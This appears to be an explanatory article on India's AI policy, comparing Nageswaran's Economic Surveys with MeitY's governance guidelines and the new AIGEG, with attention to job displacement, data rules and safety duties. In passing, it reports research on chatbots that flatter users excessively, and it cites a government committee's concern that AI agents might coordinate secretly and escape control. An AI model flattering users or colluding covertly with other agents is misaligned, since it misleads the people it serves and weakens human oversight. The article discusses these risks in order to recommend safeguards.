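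Suppose a call centre with 1,000 agents applies to use AI. The council might approve software that suggests answers to agents, allow a pilot in which AI answers simple questions alone, and defer a plan for AI to handle half of all calls. Even then, the boundaries would be hard to enforce. Changing one setting may be enough to let software that drafts answers for agents send them directly to customers. And if a third of the agents leave every year and the centre stops replacing them, it will have about 440 left after two years without dismissing anyone. An assessment that covered only planned dismissals would miss these job losses.

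Someone would also have to enforce a decision to "defer". The economists describe the council as a coordinating authority, with no power to fine a company or block a product. In discussing data rules, they call access the state's most effective lever, since companies that comply could use government datasets, join national AI programmes and compete for public contracts. The government could extend that approach to the pace of automation. A centre that runs a ministry's helpline would have reason to comply, but one whose only client is an American bank could ignore the rules.

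For that exporter, obeying could eliminate more jobs than it saved. Suppose the centre's 1,000 agents each cost ₹30,000 a month, and AI can take half the calls at a fifth of the cost per call. Automation would then cut the monthly bill from ₹30 million to ₹18 million and eliminate 500 jobs. If the centre defers, it keeps all 1,000 agents unless the bank moves to a cheaper supplier, in which case it may lose all of them. Assuming that automation would have kept the contract, deferral saves jobs on average only if the chance of losing the bank is below one half. With a rival 40 per cent cheaper, the chance is probably higher than that once the contract comes up for renewal.

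Deferral makes more sense for services that Indians buy from Indian firms. If the same rule covers every Indian telecom company, none of them can win customers by automating first. The rule would have to apply to the telecom companies themselves, because otherwise they could replace their call centres with software from a foreign supplier. The delay would mean higher prices for customers, and it would be worth that cost only if call-centre agents used the time to train for other work.

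The IT ministry set up a related inter-ministerial body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, in April 2026. A body of either kind that set the pace of adoption would have the most influence over companies and public offices that serve Indians, and the least over exporters, whose junior jobs seem to be disappearing first.

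## How much regulation does he want, and how does government policy compare?

The AI Economic Council would have influence but no power to punish, which fits the light touch that Nageswaran's Surveys generally favour. In the Economic Survey 2024-25, the ministry's economists gave the job of monitoring AI to stewarding institutions, which would work across sectors and follow the technology closely enough to spot threats and opportunities early. They said stewardship did not mean "placing restrictions on innovation" or choosing a narrow list of permitted uses. They wanted more transparency and accountability, especially in healthcare, health insurance and education, where a biased model can do serious harm.

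Accountability is harder to arrange than transparency. The economists warned that ordinary product liability may not suit AI well, and that people feel less responsible for decisions they did not make directly. If an insurer's software wrongly rejects a claim for surgery, the clerk can blame the software and the insurer can blame the company that sold it. Transparency might show the patient what went wrong, but she would still need somebody to hold responsible.

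The chapter goes much further in one sentence, which says that if AI makes economic sense for its users but not for society, policymakers "have to step in and take some hard decisions". The economists did not name the decisions. They were discussing AI's demand for power, water and land, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that saves on wages while local shops lose customers. Transparency would not solve that problem, because the firm already knows what it is doing and profits from it. Changing its behaviour would take a charge, a subsidy or a ban. The chapter therefore allows heavy intervention but gives no test for when to use it.

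### Experiment first, bind last

A year later, in the AI chapter of the 2025-26 Economic Survey, the economists recommended "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last". Their main reason is that compliance has a fixed cost, which could put an Indian start-up out of business even if it is negligible for a large American laboratory. But they also accept that having too few rules can slow adoption, since a hospital may not buy a diagnostic tool if nobody knows who is responsible for its mistakes.

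Binding duties would grow with a company's size and the risks it creates. Stricter duties would apply to companies that handle many Indians' data, train general-purpose models, earn significant revenue from Indian data or rely on government datasets. These companies would record where their training data came from and publish standard documentation for their models, along with impact assessments for high-risk uses. They would also monitor their systems after release and report harm. Existing sector regulators would oversee these duties, without an overarching AI law like the European Union's.

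A company's size is an imperfect guide to its danger, though, because a five-person start-up can sell a biased hiring filter to hundreds of employers. The economists would also impose lighter duties on companies developing Indian models and applications, which has more to do with industrial policy than with risk.

Their most detailed proposals concern data. India has so far avoided a general requirement to keep data in the country, and the economists would still let data leave. But companies that process Indian personal data on a large scale would have to keep an up-to-date copy in India, along with what they derived from it. Regulators could trace how a company had used the data and order it to delete data, or to retrain or stop using a model. Companies that profit substantially from Indian data would also have to contribute in return, choosing between training models for local needs, paying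 for research, sharing data or computing power, and supporting laboratories or training programmes.

A mirrored copy would let regulators inspect data even when it was processed abroad, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal it from. Deleting a person's records from the copy would not remove what a model had already learned from them, so regulators would still need an overseas developer's cooperation.

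### Can safety wait?

In the same chapter, the economists are much less willing to wait on safety. They compare AI with nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and call for institutions that constrain it as well as ones that enable it. They want developers to publish the results of safety evaluations as a "non-negotiable condition". AI Lab Watch, an independent group they cite, found that large companies obscured how they tested their models and offered no public evidence for the safeguards they claimed.

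Some of the dangers they describe come from deliberate misuse, such as combining cheap gene-editing kits with AI to engineer a pathogen. Others come from ordinary commercial incentives. The economists cite research on chatbots that affirm users' views and actions far more than other people would. Users trusted these chatbots more but became less willing to repair their relationships. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason not to make its chatbot less affirming.

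The economists also want firm limits on predictive policing, facial recognition, software that infers emotions or exploits psychological weaknesses, and systems that rate people by behaviour or personality. They would apply these limits to the public sector too, which would significantly restrain the state because Indian police forces already use facial recognition.

The chapter concludes that questions of accountability and safety "cannot be deferred". This is partly compatible with leaving binding duties until last, because a safety institute can test models without a new law, and the government can refuse to buy from developers that hide their results. But some binding rules would come early. The first phase of the economists' roadmap includes audit requirements for large-scale AI training, which the government would introduce through rules under its existing data protection law.

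The firm limits are harder to reconcile with the roadmap. The economists say the safety institute must be "quick to establish rules" about them, but they schedule the limits for the medium term, along with structured scenario testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A limit introduced in the second phase would not help someone whom the police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition in the first.

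The duty to publish evaluations has a similar problem, because it is not "non-negotiable" if a company can refuse it. A more consistent plan would introduce the firm limits and the duty to publish immediately, and phase in the other duties later. Small firms would lose little if the duty to publish covered only developers of the most capable models.

### What the IT ministry is building

Government AI policy comes mainly from MeitY, which has funded AI before writing many rules for it. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹103.7 billion over five years. The mission funds computing power, datasets, Indian models, applications, skills, start-ups and safety work.

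By 31 August 2025, the IndiaAI Mission was offering start-ups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Its AIKosh platform held 1,500 datasets and 217 models, and 30 applications had reached the prototype stage. The mission was also supporting four start-ups that were developing large Indian models, covering up to a quarter of their computing costs. Of that support, 40 per cent is a grant and 60 per cent is an investment that gives the government a stake. A start-up with a ₹1 billion computing bill could get up to ₹100 million as a grant and ₹150 million as investment. These figures do not show how many people use the datasets or whether the prototypes work in clinics or schools.

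They come from the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY published in November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted the document after the public sent more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier version. The committee adapted seven principles from a Reserve Bank of India report:

- Trust is the Foundation
- People First
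- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
- Understandable by Design
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

The committee's "Innovation over Restraint" principle prefers responsible innovation to cautionary restraint "all other things being equal", which makes it less opposed to Nageswaran's caution than its name suggests. If one use of AI would put thousands of people out of work and another would not, other things are not equal, so the principle does not settle the argument.

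The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws already covered many of the risks. Criminal law, for example, can deal with someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person. Where the law fell short, the committee wanted targeted amendments. It recommended reviewing the law that prohibits tests to determine the sex of a foetus for non-medical reasons, because AI that analyses medical images could reveal the sex. It also wanted clearer rules on liability, since the legal immunity for platforms that carry other people's posts may not cover AI systems that generate their own content.

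For most other risks, the committee preferred voluntary standards, which regulators could later make mandatory. It proposed a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. It also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise the group, and a larger role for the recently established AI Safety Institute in testing and research.

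### The case for spreading AI widely

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw stressed large-scale diffusion of AI, economic viability and "techno-legal" governance, according to Digital India. Techno-legal governance means building legal requirements into the technology, for instance with a data-sharing system that releases records only with a consent token.

The case for diffusion is strong where AI provides a service people now lack. A rural clinic with no radiologist can use AI to screen for cancer without displacing one. The 2025-26 Economic Survey gives similar examples, including AI-enabled networks that have improved market access and prices for 1.8 million farmers. Delaying such uses would do patients and farmers a lot of harm and protect hardly any jobs. Light rules also make it easier for small Indian companies to offer these services.

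Other ministries have taken a similar line. According to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that AI governance must preserve human oversight. He also promoted India's "AI for All" approach as a way to spread growth without stifling innovation.

### Where the Surveys and MeitY differ

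| Issue | Economic Surveys | IndiaAI Mission and Governance Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Phase in AI as skills and institutions become ready | Speed up adoption, with help for small firms |
| Jobs | Assess effects on workers before major deployments | Expect AI to create growth and jobs; expand training |
| Models | Favour small models for particular sectors | Support large Indian models as well as small ones |
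| Binding duties | Add them gradually, according to size and risk | Use existing laws and voluntary measures first |
| Safety | Publish evaluations and set firm limits on some uses | Assess risks, record incidents and require human oversight in sensitive sectors |

Nageswaran and the government agree most closely on binding duties. Both reject a single AI law for now, want to rely on existing regulators and expect some voluntary measures to become compulsory. The Economic Survey 2025-26 says India should build on MeitY's work.

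Nageswaran's position and government policy differ most on jobs. The Governance Guidelines list six kinds of risk, from malicious use to loss of control over AI systems, but not mass displacement. They include labour among several subjects that the AI Safety Institute should forecast. The committee also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which would make it hard to enforce a decision to "defer" a use of AI. The safety nets that the Surveys recommend have no budget, unlike the IndiaAI Mission.

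MeitY's committee also wants tax rebates, loans and subsidised computing to help small businesses adopt AI. Under its proposal, a textile company could get the same help for replacing its quality inspectors as for making them more productive. The government could bring this policy closer to Nageswaran's position by offering better terms to companies that retrain their staff, although it would have to check that the retraining was real.

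The economists and the government disagree less about models than it looks. The economists prefer small models because India lacks the capital, chips, power and water to compete at the frontier. They tested this idea by simulating ten years of data-centre expansion. Even when finance was plentiful, many operators were waiting for chips. But the simulation assumed uncertain access to chips and long delivery times, so the result partly reflects its assumptions. The economists acknowledge that building large models will teach Indian engineers skills they can use on small ones, and MeitY's committee also encourages "lightweight" models.

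On safety, each side is stricter in some respects. The committee asks companies to publish transparency reports but lets them send any report containing sensitive or proprietary information to regulators in confidence. A developer could use that exception to hide an embarrassing result. The economists' demand for publication is better, though it needs an exception for details that would help someone build a weapon. The committee says more about losing control of AI, including the risk that AI agents might coordinate secretly. It recommends human review at critical decision points and suggests automatic circuit breakers where software acts too quickly for that, as in high-speed trading.

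### One body for both

In April 2026, MeitY combined the two approaches in the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The government's IndiaAI website says both the Governance Guidelines and the Economic Survey had highlighted the need for such a body. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* describes the group as India's first formal, top-level inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy.

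MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the order that created the group, gives it nine tasks. Six, including coordinating policy and studying gaps in the law, follow the Governance Guidelines almost word for word. The other three come from the Survey's proposals for an AI Economic Council: drawing up the ten-year jobs roadmap, sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and assessing effects on workers in advance.

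Nageswaran holds one of the group's ten seats because of his office. Vaishnaw chairs the group, and his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair. The other members are the government's principal scientific adviser, the head of the policy think tank NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the senior civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY.

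Within three months of the Survey's publication, the order adopted much of its language. The economists had wanted the AI Economic Council to be separate from the body that governs AI, but the order combined the two. In the combined group, the minister responsible for promoting AI also leads decisions about which uses to delay. MeitY's own committee had suggested the principal scientific adviser as chair. Still, a separate council might have been easy for other ministries to ignore, and Nageswaran can now raise the effect on jobs directly with the IT minister.

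The group must plan for displaced workers, but the ministries for labour, skills and education have no seats on it. The sector regulators have none either, although MeitY's committee had proposed including the Reserve Bank and the regulators for securities, telecoms and competition. IndiaAI says regulators will keep their roles in their own sectors, but the Reserve Bank could still have to enforce a decision about AI in banking that it had no part in making. Leaving regulators out keeps the group small and may help them stay independent of ministers. Inviting them to meetings that concern their sectors would address much of the problem.

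The group's expert committee also leans towards technology. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) makes the ministry's top civil servant its chair. Its members include Ravindran and the director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, along with representatives of three industry bodies. One of these is NASSCOM, which represents the technology and outsourcing companies whose junior jobs are most at risk. MeitY said the experts came from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The committee's terms of reference cover AI's capabilities, risks, regulation and diplomacy, but do not mention jobs. Much of the work on employment may therefore fall to Nageswaran and his staff.

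### Towards binding rules

Soon after AIGEG was created, senior officials said they expected it to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The framework would cover every company offering AI tools in India, including foreign ones, and set boundaries for their products. The officials also expected the group to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, and to consult on which jobs AI would affect.

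A unified framework could go further than the Survey and the Governance Guidelines, which both opposed a single AI law. It could still fit their approach if it defined companies' responsibilities and left enforcement to sector regulators. But the officials were describing what they expected the group to propose, which is weaker evidence than a draft law.

India has adopted some narrower binding rules. Since February 2026, amended rules for online platforms have required labels on AI-generated audio, images and video that could pass for real. The government also issued rules under its data protection law in November 2025, and most duties for companies are due to begin in May 2027. These measures follow the Governance Guidelines' preference for adapting existing law. They neither require developers to publish safety evaluations nor control how quickly companies automate. Some commentators wanted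 faster action, and Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argued in September that Indian legislation on AI safety could immediately use three "critical levers".

Rules on labelling and privacy let companies keep adopting AI if they meet certain conditions. AIGEG can classify a use of AI as "defer" but, like the proposed council, it has no power under its terms of reference to stop a company from going ahead. Stopping a company would take a regulator's order or a new law.
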